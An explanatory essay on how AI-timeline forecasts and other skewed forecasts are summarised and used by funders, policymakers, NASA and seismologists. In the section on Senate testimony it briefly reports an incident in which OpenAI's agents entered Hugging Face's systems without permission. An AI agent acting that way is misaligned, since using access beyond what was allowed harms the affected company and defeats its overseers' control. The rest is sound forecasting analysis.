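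The mode is a poor guide to how much Kokotajlo changed his mind. It moved by only a year between April 2025 and January 2026, while his median moved by two and a half years. A newspaper that compared the old mode with the new one would have understated the change, despite using the same statistic for both forecasts. Comparing his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 would have been more informative. Lifland recalled on AXRP that this probability was still 20% after the January forecast.

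### The forecasts since January

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, moving Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. This put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029, only a year later than it had been when *AI 2027* came out. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to replace a company's programmers.

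The August update gave three points on each author's distribution for an Automated Coder, which makes their disagreement much easier to see:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts' 10% dates are within five months of each other, their medians span a little over two years, and their 90% dates span forty years. Someone preparing for early automation could therefore treat the forecasts as nearly the same, but the differences matter when deciding whether to fund a twenty-year research programme. Kokotajlo thinks automation will very probably arrive before such a programme ends, while Lifland gives a substantial chance that it won't.

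Lifland and colleagues also clarified in August that their forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible. The project's earlier supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. This makes even a comparison between two medians uncertain. If a January median allowed for government intervention and the August one did not, some of the change between them came from the new condition rather than from news about AI.

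The newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), brought a much larger change. It responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

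All the authors now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that expert-level AI will arrive before 2028. Their different methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

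The post's subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", where an intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. "After all" suggests that the authors have returned to their original forecast, but their new claim is stronger. In April 2025, 2027 was the most likely single year, while Kokotajlo's median for the explosion was 2028 and most of his colleagues had later medians. In November 2026, all of them thought it more likely than not that AI would overtake human researchers during 2027. Lifland's change is especially large, since in August his median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030. Readers who compare only the two headline years would miss this change, just as those who compared 2027 with 2034 would have overestimated the earlier one.

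Critics also oversimplify these forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accurately reports the range of 35% to 65% but then summarises it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. An author who gives 35% thinks expert-level AI will probably not arrive by then. Tadepalli's main objection depends less on this shorthand. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and is a poor guide to how quickly such AI would become superhuman at everything else, which would be a reason to doubt even a 35% chance.

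### Building a scenario around the most likely year

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are often too vague to be useful, so they aimed to be concrete, even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. A concrete scenario needs dates, and the modal year is a reasonable choice. A story set at the median would have been no more likely to come true in detail, and Lifland's median was three years later than Kokotajlo's, so no date could have matched both.

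The scenario's concrete predictions also let readers check it against events before the milestone arrives, which a bare distribution does not. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the original analysis, averaging individual predictions instead of categories of prediction gave 75%, and taking the median of individual predictions gave 84%.

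The AI 2027 team also disclosed that 2027 was not their median, but they didn't make this easy to find. Alexander said so openly in his announcement, but the scenario's introduction did not identify 2027 as the modal year until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then many readers knew the scenario mainly by its title. Lifland said on AXRP that the name had contributed to people focusing on timelines more than the team expected, and that some had been annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median. He still thought that many people had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon.

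A title with a year in it gets attention, but readers will treat the year as the forecast regardless of the introduction. Some may also dismiss the authors if 2027 passes without incident, as Ord warned. A title without a year would probably have avoided some of this, but we can't tell how much because there was no version of the scenario with a different title.

*AI 2027*'s team wrote the scenario one period at a time, in order, which raises another objection. If authors choose the most likely next step each time, the resulting date can be much earlier than the most likely date for the whole sequence. Suppose a milestone needs four stages in a row, and the current stage has a 10% chance of finishing in any month. As in the earlier example of a 10% yearly chance, each stage is most likely to finish in its first period, so adding the four most likely lengths gives four months. But the most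 likely total is 30 or 31 months, and the median is 37. Real stages are rarely most likely to finish so early, so the error will usually be smaller, but for right-skewed delays the date will generally still be too early.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can also make a story too uneventful. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome would never include such an event, even though there is a 63% chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid this problem but had probably not gone far enough.

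These objections apply more to the scenario's details than to its year. Kokotajlo already had an overall forecast centred on 2027 when the team began writing, so the date did not come from adding up the steps. The objections would be more serious for a scenario whose writers had no such forecast and took the date from the story itself.

The year in the title of the team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has yet another meaning. The scenario describes what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do, and 2040 is when superintelligence arrives after the US and China deliberately delay it. Without that delay, it would have arrived in 2030. Readers who treat the titles as successive forecasts will wrongly conclude that the team has moved its date back by thirteen years.

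## How funders, researchers and policy analysts have planned with timeline forecasts

Some organisations have had to commit staff, money or political effort based on a timeline forecast, and they have used quite different summaries of those forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is an early and well-documented example. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a major priority without naming a year in which it expected such AI to arrive.

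### Open Philanthropy's 10% within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave the forecast behind its decision to prioritise risks from advanced AI. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would be developed within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a much more thorough investigation would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

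Karnofsky gave two lower bounds, 1% and 10%, but no median or most likely date. A lower bound can be enough for a yes-or-no decision, because a precaution is worth taking at any probability above its threshold. Giving two bounds also shows how much a decision depends on the less certain one. The 1% bound was enough to justify work worth doing at any probability above 0.5%, but work that needed a probability of 5% depended on the 10% bound, in which Karnofsky had only moderate confidence.

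The evidence was thin, and he admitted that forecasting transformative AI might be "an entirely futile exercise". He thought the best available survey was Müller and Bostrom's, particularly the answers from its group of leading AI researchers. Their median answer for the year by which there was a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024, and their mean answer was 2034. Both years fell inside the 20-year window, so the choice between mean and median made no difference here, although it had moved the 50% date for the whole survey by about four decades.

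Karnofsky suspected that most survey respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, young AI researchers he described as close friends and not a representative sample. They and three others drew up a list of the main unsolved problems in AI, and their combined views also pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

Karnofsky accepted that failing to rule something out is no reason to call it reasonably likely. To show that he did not assign 10% freely, he gave 5% or less to two other developments within 20 years: meat grown from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat, and a pill that worked extremely well against a broad range of cancers. These lower estimates help answer the objection that anyone can attach 10% to a frightening possibility and then multiply it by the stakes. They show that he distinguished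 between claims, though he could still have been wrong about AI.

### What the forecast supported

In 2016, the organisation committed mostly staff time. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called this a larger bet than the organisation was placing on any other cause that year, measured in senior staff hours. He was not sure that large grants were available. The organisation planned to review its progress after about a year and reconsider the commitment.

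The field was so small that a modest amount of money would have made a large difference to it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two institutes in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. So the forecast only had to justify a fairly inexpensive commitment that the funder could abandon. The forecast alone couldn't have justified any particular grant, because that would also have required an estimate of how much the grant reduced the risk.

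The forecast also raised the priority Karnofsky gave AI risk, but he would have kept it as a focus area even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible. He thought the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years.

He used twenty years as his definition of urgent because philanthropy often works by helping organisations and research fields to grow, which can take decades. A funder that waits until a problem is five years away can no longer do most of what it is good at. He thought transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away, so his median could have been distant or undefined. Reporting only that median would have hidden the chance of earlier arrival that justified starting work now.

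The 20-year figure does not measure the chance that the money does some good. If the 10% is spread evenly over the period and a new field takes ten years to mature, half of the 10% falls before the field is ready. But a mature field would remain useful after 2036, when Karnofsky thought most of the probability lay. A funder can use the 20-year window to decide whether to hurry, but would need the lead-time calculation described earlier to choose between grants.

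He had another reason to concentrate on early arrival. He used to think that technical safety work done in 2016 would be irrelevant because AI methods would change so much before transformative AI came. That worry is much weaker if transformative AI comes within 20 years, because its methods are then more likely to resemble today's. Early scenarios therefore had more leverage and deserved more of his attention than their probability alone would suggest.

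### The year 2036 and Karnofsky's three points

In a later note defining transformative AI, Open Philanthropy restated the claim as at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036. This replaced a moving window with a fixed date, which its researchers then used for new forecasts.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculated the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 for someone who knew only how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. He began with a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace, under which the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2) after N failures. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

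65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this far too high, because Laplace's rule gives AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the yearly chance after 64 failures is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 falls to 4%. The chance by 2036 rises again if an attempt means a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power, since both were growing fast. Davidson started with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, weighed these versions, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

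A range like that is awkward for a funder with a threshold of 10%. But Davidson had deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI seemed to be, so his figure was a starting point to adjust. He also showed that 65 years without AGI was a poor reason to be confident that it wouldn't arrive soon. A probability below about 5% by 2036 required believing from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

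Later in 2021, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, combined this report with others that Open Philanthropy had produced to guide its grants. He summarised his own view in three points:

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cost of training a model as large as a human brain | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
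| Davidson | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

Probabilities by fixed dates suited this comparison well because Davidson's forecast has no median before 2100. A comparison of medians would have had to leave it out or list it as "after 2100". In the survey row, as in the expert surveys, a minority of respondents saw a differently worded question and gave much later dates, which weakens the result.

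The three points also show how a planner can act on an early date without thinking it the most likely. If we take "over 10%" as exactly 10%, Karnofsky's forecast gives about 0.7 percentage points a year up to 2036, 1.7 points a year from then until 2060, and 0.4 points a year for the rest of the century. He thought arrival more likely in an average year of the 2040s than in an average year of the 2020s, but he stressed 2036 because of what a funder could do about it. The remaining third of the probability covers both "after 2100" and "never", and the difference between them would not matter for most grants made in 2021.

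Because the date was fixed, the claim became slightly stronger over time. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over 20 years and nothing happens in the first five, about 8% is left for the other fifteen. Karnofsky still said "more than 10%" in 2021, so either he had raised his estimate or his original estimate had been well above the 10% he gave as a lower bound. A funder who repeats "10% within 20 years" every year makes a different claim each time, and should say whether the deadline is fixed or moves each year.

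Karnofsky's three points mattered outside Open Philanthropy too. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an independent critique, targeted them partly because he arguably influenced how people concerned with the long-term future set their priorities. Ten years into the original window, his 10% looks cautious. Metaculus forecasters now give a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036 on their definition, and even the expert panel, which expects much slower progress, gives about 20% by 2039. These forecasts don't show whether the money was well spent, which depends on what the work achieved.

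### 2030 as a forecast and as a planning horizon

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published "Will we have AGI by 2030?", which argued that there was a significant chance of it. That claim gives a date but no numerical probability. Someone who would act at a 10% chance and someone who would act only at 40% could both take "significant" as support for acting, even though the probability might be high enough only for the first.

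Todd argued in his article that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and building better software around them so they could act as agents. When he reviewed the article in October 2026, all four were still working, but most of his wrong forecasts about specific capabilities had predicted slower progress than occurred. He had separately forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

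Todd explains the errors by saying that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last or progress would fall back to its older rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between. Such a forecast can be a fair average, but it describes a future that neither trend leads to. A planner would have been better off with a separate forecast for each trend and a probability for the faster one.

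Todd's review includes an even bigger miss. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, which he calls woefully off. Still, his 7% was high enough to justify any precaution worth taking at 5%, while a planner who saw only the 2054 median would have had no reason to prepare for a solution in the 2020s.

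Todd scored the speed of progress, which doesn't settle whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and a claim of a "significant chance" is consistent with either outcome. Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a claim that is much easier to test. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought quotes two of Amodei's statements from early 2025. In January, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", which gives a modal period but no probability. In February, he said that a comparable level of AI would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If 2030 ends without it, the second statement will have failed badly, but the first could still have been a fair description of a wide forecast.

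A planner can also use 2030 without forecasting anything. The RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends investments that would be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and gives no probability for either year. The dates are used only to test plans. Dates can also help people coordinate, as RAND illustrates with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows at a steady rate, which chip companies, investors and governments adopted as a shared timetable. But if someone quotes a planning date as a forecast, readers may think the planners expect transformative AI in that year.

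### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

On 30 September 2026, lawmakers heard an explicit probability at a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", held by a subcommittee of the US Senate's Homeland Security committee. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that much of the hearing concerned an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without permission.

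Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) gave senators a median in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, guessing that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would succeed by the end of 2028 in training AI to do the whole research process, not only the coding. He also said that it "could happen any year now". His forecast was for the automation of AI research, so it would be wrong to read it as a "50% chance of superintelligence by 2028".

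This was much clearer than a bare year, since it gave the probability, the deadline and the milestone. For the policies he was proposing, though, an earlier percentile would have been more useful. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be far more transparent and to use less of their computing power to automate research, for example 10% instead of around half. If a law on either took two years to pass and come into force, it would take effect in the autumn of 2028. By then, according to his forecast, there was a nearly 50% chance that the milestone would already have been reached. His phrase "any year now" gave no probability for this risk. The month before, he had given a 10% chance of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by January 2027. With a comparable figure for automated research, the senators would have known how soon a cautious government should be ready.

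The number was also soon out of date. Six weeks after the hearing, Kokotajlo and his colleagues all thought that an AI better than the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The milestones differ slightly, but anyone in the Senate still planning around the end of 2028 was probably using a forecast about a year too late.

Set side by side, the statements give planners very different amounts to work with:

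| Statement | Summary | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016: transformative AI within 20 years | Probability by a date | At least 10% |
| Amodei, January 2025: most likely in 2026–2027 | Modal period | None |
| Amodei, February 2025: almost certainly by 2030 | Probability by a date | High, but only in words |
| Todd, March 2025: AGI by 2030 | Probability by a date | "Significant" |
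| RAND, 2026: plans that work for 2030 or 2050 | Planning horizon | None |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026: automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Median | About 50% |

Testimony to a committee shows only what a witness told lawmakers. It doesn't mean that the Senate, or any government department, adopted his date.

### Ord's case for planning with the whole distribution

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution over timelines and plan with all of it, rather than look for the right single number. Well-informed people disagree widely about timelines, and he argues that a narrow forecast requires believing that the people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly.

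His split of Kokotajlo's January forecast by presidential term, given earlier, shows how this affects planning. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the ones we have now. By 2035, the leading companies may have failed, unemployment may have changed what the public will accept, and China may have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. A plan that depends on particular officials and companies suits the 28% of the forecast that falls in the current term, but most of the other 72% requires work that would still be useful after those officials and companies are gone.

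Ord imagines explaining such a forecast to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". He concedes that this undersells the forecast but thinks it is a much better summary than "4 years". A minister who hears that the experts have no idea may feel free to choose whichever date is most convenient, a weakness Ord half acknowledges. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider that credible too. But the mayor has a probability to act on, which "no idea" leaves out. The four percentages by presidential term include that information and are almost as simple.

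A timeline distribution can support slow projects even when early arrival is a serious possibility. In Ord's example, the chance that AI arrives first reduces the expected value of writing a new book by only a fifth. An author should therefore still choose the book over a project with immediate benefits if, ignoring timelines, the book would do at least 1.25 times as much good.

The calculation treats the book as worthless if AI arrives within five years and fully effective if it arrives any later. If the book's influence instead built up steadily between the fifth and tenth years, the loss would be larger. Ord's median is 2038, about twelve years after he wrote. Interpolating linearly between his figures suggests that the book would keep about 70% of its value, so it would have to be about 1.4 times as good as the alternative.

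The choice of forecast matters more than this refinement. On Kokotajlo's January figures, about 46% of the probability fell within five years, so a five-year project had to be 1.8 times as good as one that paid off immediately. In November, he and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. A five-year project begun then would need to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good, and probably a good deal more, because that range leaves out the chance of such AI arriving later in the five years. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, which would be enough in many of these cases. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for timelines.

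Ord supports this with two of his own projects. While writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI might arrive too soon for the book to matter, but there turned out to be enough time. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, has grown to more than 10,000 members. These cases show how much slow work can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about the chance of having enough time, because we can only look back on such successes if AGI did not arrive first.

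### How much extra weight early dates deserve

Planners who use the whole distribution can still give some periods more attention than their probability alone would justify. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do this for early arrival, because the world will be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be giving early arrival too much weight, and may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

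He acknowledges that his evidence is weak. He sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but he doesn't know how the field as a whole divides its time, and people may call for one kind of work while most of them do another. How much short-timeline work is too much also depends on the forecast. The budget rule described earlier assumes that each doubling of spending on a period brings the same additional benefit. Under that rule and the example distribution, a funder who puts 80% of the budget into preparing for AGI before 2030 must believe that money does about 20 times as much good if AGI comes then as if it comes later, which is hard to defend. A funder who gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2030 would only have to believe that it does four times as much good.

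Ord wrote when Kokotajlo's median was still 2030. Since then, Todd's review has shown that most forecasters underestimated progress over the past 18 months, and Kokotajlo's team has moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Both are reasons for specialists to lean further towards early dates than they should have at the start of 2026, so Ord's warning is now somewhat weaker. It would still apply to a field that had given up on slow work entirely, since even Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that automated coding would not arrive until after October 2070.

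### RAND's advice

RAND responds to the same uncertainty by relying less on probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review drafted mostly by language models under the direction of RAND researchers, advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Similarly, defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose situations that are plausible, serious and difficult, and work out responses.

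This approach is useful when experts disagree as much as they do about AGI, and it avoids the false precision of basing a policy on whether the chance is 16% or 19%. But "plausible" still acts as a threshold. A government cannot prepare for everything, so someone eventually has to decide whether a scenario is likely enough to fund instead of another.

The review argues convincingly that officials often ignore forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them much in judging whether a given policy would change that chance. It recommends asking conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic strategies. The answers supply the figure that the threshold rule uses for the loss a precaution averts, which a forecast of dates doesn't include.

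RAND then matches the timing of policy to its subject:

- **Security and safety.** Governments should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, before companies deploy it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Research, infrastructure and talent.** Support should continue whatever the forecasts say, because such investments take years to mature and stopping and starting is costly.
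- **Jobs and the economy.** Measures can wait for observed effects on employment, wages and productivity, but governments must build the means of responding in advance.

The security advice is close to the readiness rule. RAND thinks that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too soon, which is a reason to plan for an early percentile. RAND doesn't say which percentile. In the earlier example, the date moved from January 2031 to early 2029 when we assumed that being late was nine times as harmful as being early, instead of three times. An agency deciding when a testing laboratory must open would have to choose a ratio like this, even if only roughly.

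Todd's review offers some support for this approach in economic policy. AI beat almost every forecast in mathematics, yet he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. A government that had tied unemployment policy to mathematics scores would have acted too soon. The approach would fail if AI displaced workers faster than the state could respond, which RAND accepts could happen. Money for higher unemployment benefits, places on retraining courses and benefits that move with workers between jobs all take years to arrange. A government can therefore wait for the statistics before switching these measures on, but it still needs a forecast to decide whether to build them.

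RAND takes the harms of preparing too early more seriously than most advocates of short timelines do. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Premature or badly designed regulation can burden small companies more than large ones, hold back open-source developers, and block defensive uses of AI. It may also discourage research, a loss that is almost impossible to count. By contrast, the harm from failing to prepare is vivid and someone can be blamed for it, so officials may give it too much weight. RAND warns that an argument from catastrophe, taken far enough, could justify almost any precaution.

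These costs are the E in the readiness rule, the yearly cost of being early, and they differ enormously between measures. A team that tests AI models is useful even if AGI is decades away, so its E is small and it should start soon. A strict licensing law might have a large E, so using the same start date for both would be a serious mistake.

RAND also suggests developments that should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or companies automating more than half of AI research. It advises against tying automatic responses to them, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. That is a fair description of the past, but it could equally be a reason to decide on responses in advance. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic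 and OpenAI. Coding is only part of research, but a government that hasn't planned for half of AI research being automated may have little time to decide what to do when it happens.

The review dismisses dates too readily when it calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". If a law takes two years to come into force, that difference determines whether it does so in time.

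### Three decisions

Three decisions with different timings show where the approaches part company. Each starts at the beginning of 2027 and uses the example distribution:

| Decision | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | Ready in one year, then current for three | 23% chance that AGI arrives while the plan is current |
| Research programme | Results after five years | 68% chance that the results come before AGI |
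| Training pipeline | Two years to set up and two to train each class, with ten yearly classes graduating from 2031 to 2040 | On average, five classes graduate before AGI |

The emergency plan is easy to justify on almost any approach because it costs little. RAND would write it because the scenario is plausible and serious, and Ord would write it as a hedge. Since the plan will soon be out of date, it can name today's officials and companies. Karnofsky's statistic supports it less directly, because a 10% chance spread evenly over 20 years leaves only 1.5% for the three years that matter. That would still justify a plan costing $1 million if it averted a loss of $100 million. The only serious mistake would be to wait until AGI seemed more likely than not, since the cumulative probability in the example distribution doesn't pass 50% until 2035.

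Whether a director funds a five-year research programme depends on how they use the forecast. A director who treats 2030 as the date of AGI will cancel it because the results would come two years too late, while one who plans around the median will fund it but may overlook the 32% chance that it finishes too late. Ord's method is to compare the programme with alternatives, such as a two-year project with a 92% chance of finishing in time. The five-year programme is then the better choice if its results would be worth at least 35% more than the shorter project's. RAND's advice to support research whatever the forecasts say protects the overall research budget but doesn't help the director choose between the two.

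Treating 2030 as a deadline makes the training pipeline look like the worst option, because nobody would have graduated by then. Karnofsky, Ord and RAND all favour this kind of slow investment. Under this forecast, an average of five of the ten classes would graduate before AGI, which suggests that they are right. The investment is still a gamble, because there is a 24% chance that no class graduates in time and a 31% chance that all ten do, while the chance of exactly five is only about 5%.

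RAND's phrase "regardless of timeline beliefs" is too strong for a training pipeline. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before 2031 should fund something else, unless the graduates would be just as useful after AGI arrives. But RAND is right that a pipeline shouldn't follow every change in the forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by January 2026 and earlier again by April. A university that closed its course after the first change and reopened it after the second would have lost a class of graduates unnecessarily.

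A planner who is unsure about the pipeline can also make it faster. If the organisers could set it up in one year instead of two, an extra class would graduate at the start of 2030. That class would have an 84% chance of graduating before AGI, which is higher than the chance for any of the original ten classes.

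## How other fields choose a summary for skewed times and costs

Fields that have long worked with skewed forecasts use different statistics to summarise them. NASA budgets at a high percentile, earthquake forecasters give a probability for a fixed period, cancer researchers report a median alongside the share of patients alive at set times, and the Bank of England centred its inflation forecasts on the mode.

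### NASA's 70% rule

A spacecraft can easily cost twice its budget but hardly ever costs half of it. NASA therefore requires large projects to estimate a joint confidence level, which is the chance of finishing both within a given budget and by a given date. The project team gives optimistic, most likely and pessimistic values for each cost and task duration, adds specific risks such as a failed test, and simulates the project thousands of times.

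Since 2009 NASA's policy has been to budget at the 70% level, a combination of cost and date that 70% of the simulated projects meet. The project manager may get only enough money for the 50% level, and headquarters keeps the difference in reserve. GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration's Schedule Management Handbook* notes that anyone who approves a level below 70% must justify it in writing. (GAO is the US Congress's audit office.)

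The rule is stricter than it sounds because "joint" means that a project must meet both its budget and its date. If a project had an 80% chance of meeting its budget and an independent 80% chance of meeting its date, its joint level would be only 64%. In practice, delays cost money, so late projects tend to go over budget too, and the joint level is somewhat higher than 64%.

The obvious alternative is to add up the most likely duration of every task, which gives too short a total, as it did for the four-stage milestone in the discussion of *AI 2027*. Suppose a project has ten tasks, one after another. Each takes at least 4 months and at most 12, and is most likely to take 5. If the probability rises in a straight line to the peak at 5 and falls in a straight line to 12, the totals are:

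| Estimate of the total | Months |
|---|---|
| Sum of the most likely durations | 50 |
| Sum of the average durations | 70 |
| 70% level, if the tasks are independent | 73 |
| 70% level, if all tasks run early or late together | 79 |

The tasks' average durations always add up to the project's average duration, whether or not the tasks affect each other. Their most likely durations don't add up to the project's most likely duration, because a task here can finish at most one month early but up to seven months late. Each task has a 1 in 8 chance of finishing within 5 months, its most likely duration. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the whole project finishes within 50 months is well under 1 in 1,000. If they all run early or late together, it is 1 in 8, so NASA's models must also include how strongly the tasks are linked.

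The results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) reports that ten projects with such an analysis had launched by August 2015. Five stayed within budget, and only two of the other five went over by more than 10%. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 large projects went over budget, and the average overrun was 53%.

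A project with a 70% chance of meeting both its budget and its date must have at least a 70% chance of meeting its budget, so about seven of the ten should have met theirs. Five did, which is not far off, since five or fewer would do so about 15% of the time even if the chance were exactly 70%. The ten projects cost $6.34 billion in total, against budgets of $6.38 billion, because savings on some covered the overruns on others. NASA relies on this pooling, and the auditors doubted that the same percentage suited a programme with only one project.

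Some of the improvement is an artefact of the baseline used to measure overruns. The audit lists a 3% overrun for the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, but NASA had reset the mission's budget after it missed a launch date. Its cost of $1,769 million was 83% over the original 2006 figure of $969 million. The early launches were also mostly smaller, simpler missions. Managers of the Mars orbiter MAVEN, which came in 17% under budget, credited good project management rather than the new analysis.

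The auditors also found that several teams had chosen a confidence level to match the estimate they already had. A percentile rule offers little protection if people can adjust the distribution until the percentile gives the number they want. It also doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of. *NASA Acquisition Management*, a GAO page archived in 2021, records that NASA drew up a new plan in December 2018 after several of its highest-profile missions exceeded their planned costs and schedules. The James Webb Space Telescope had been through a confidence-level analysis and was due to launch in October 2018, but it launched in December 2021.

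### Earthquake probabilities and average intervals

The Hayward Fault runs through the densely populated eastern side of San Francisco Bay. The US Geological Survey's *The Hayward Fault* dates the last six large earthquakes on the fault's southern part to 1134, 1317, 1475, 1629, 1725 and 1868. The gaps between them range from about 95 to 183 years and average about 150. An average gap after 1868 would have put the next earthquake at about 2018.

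The average interval alone does not determine the chance of a quake in the next 30 years. If earthquakes struck at random, regardless of when the last one happened, an average gap of 150 years would give

1 − e^(−30/150) ≈ 18%

for any 30-year period. But most seismologists think that a large quake releases strain, which then takes decades to build up again. Field, Biasi and colleagues, in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, represent this with a right-skewed distribution of gaps that gives nearly the same results as a lognormal. For an average gap of 150 years and a standard deviation of 40% of that, the middle of the three values they use for quakes just above magnitude 6.7, a lognormal gives:

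| Start of the 30-year period | Quakes at random | Strain builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a quake | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 75 years after | 18% | 19% |
| Start of 2027, 158 years after | 18% | 41% |

The average interval between quakes is 150 years in every cell of the table. A resident deciding whether to strengthen a house needs the percentage, which also depends on how much the intervals vary and how long ago the last quake was.

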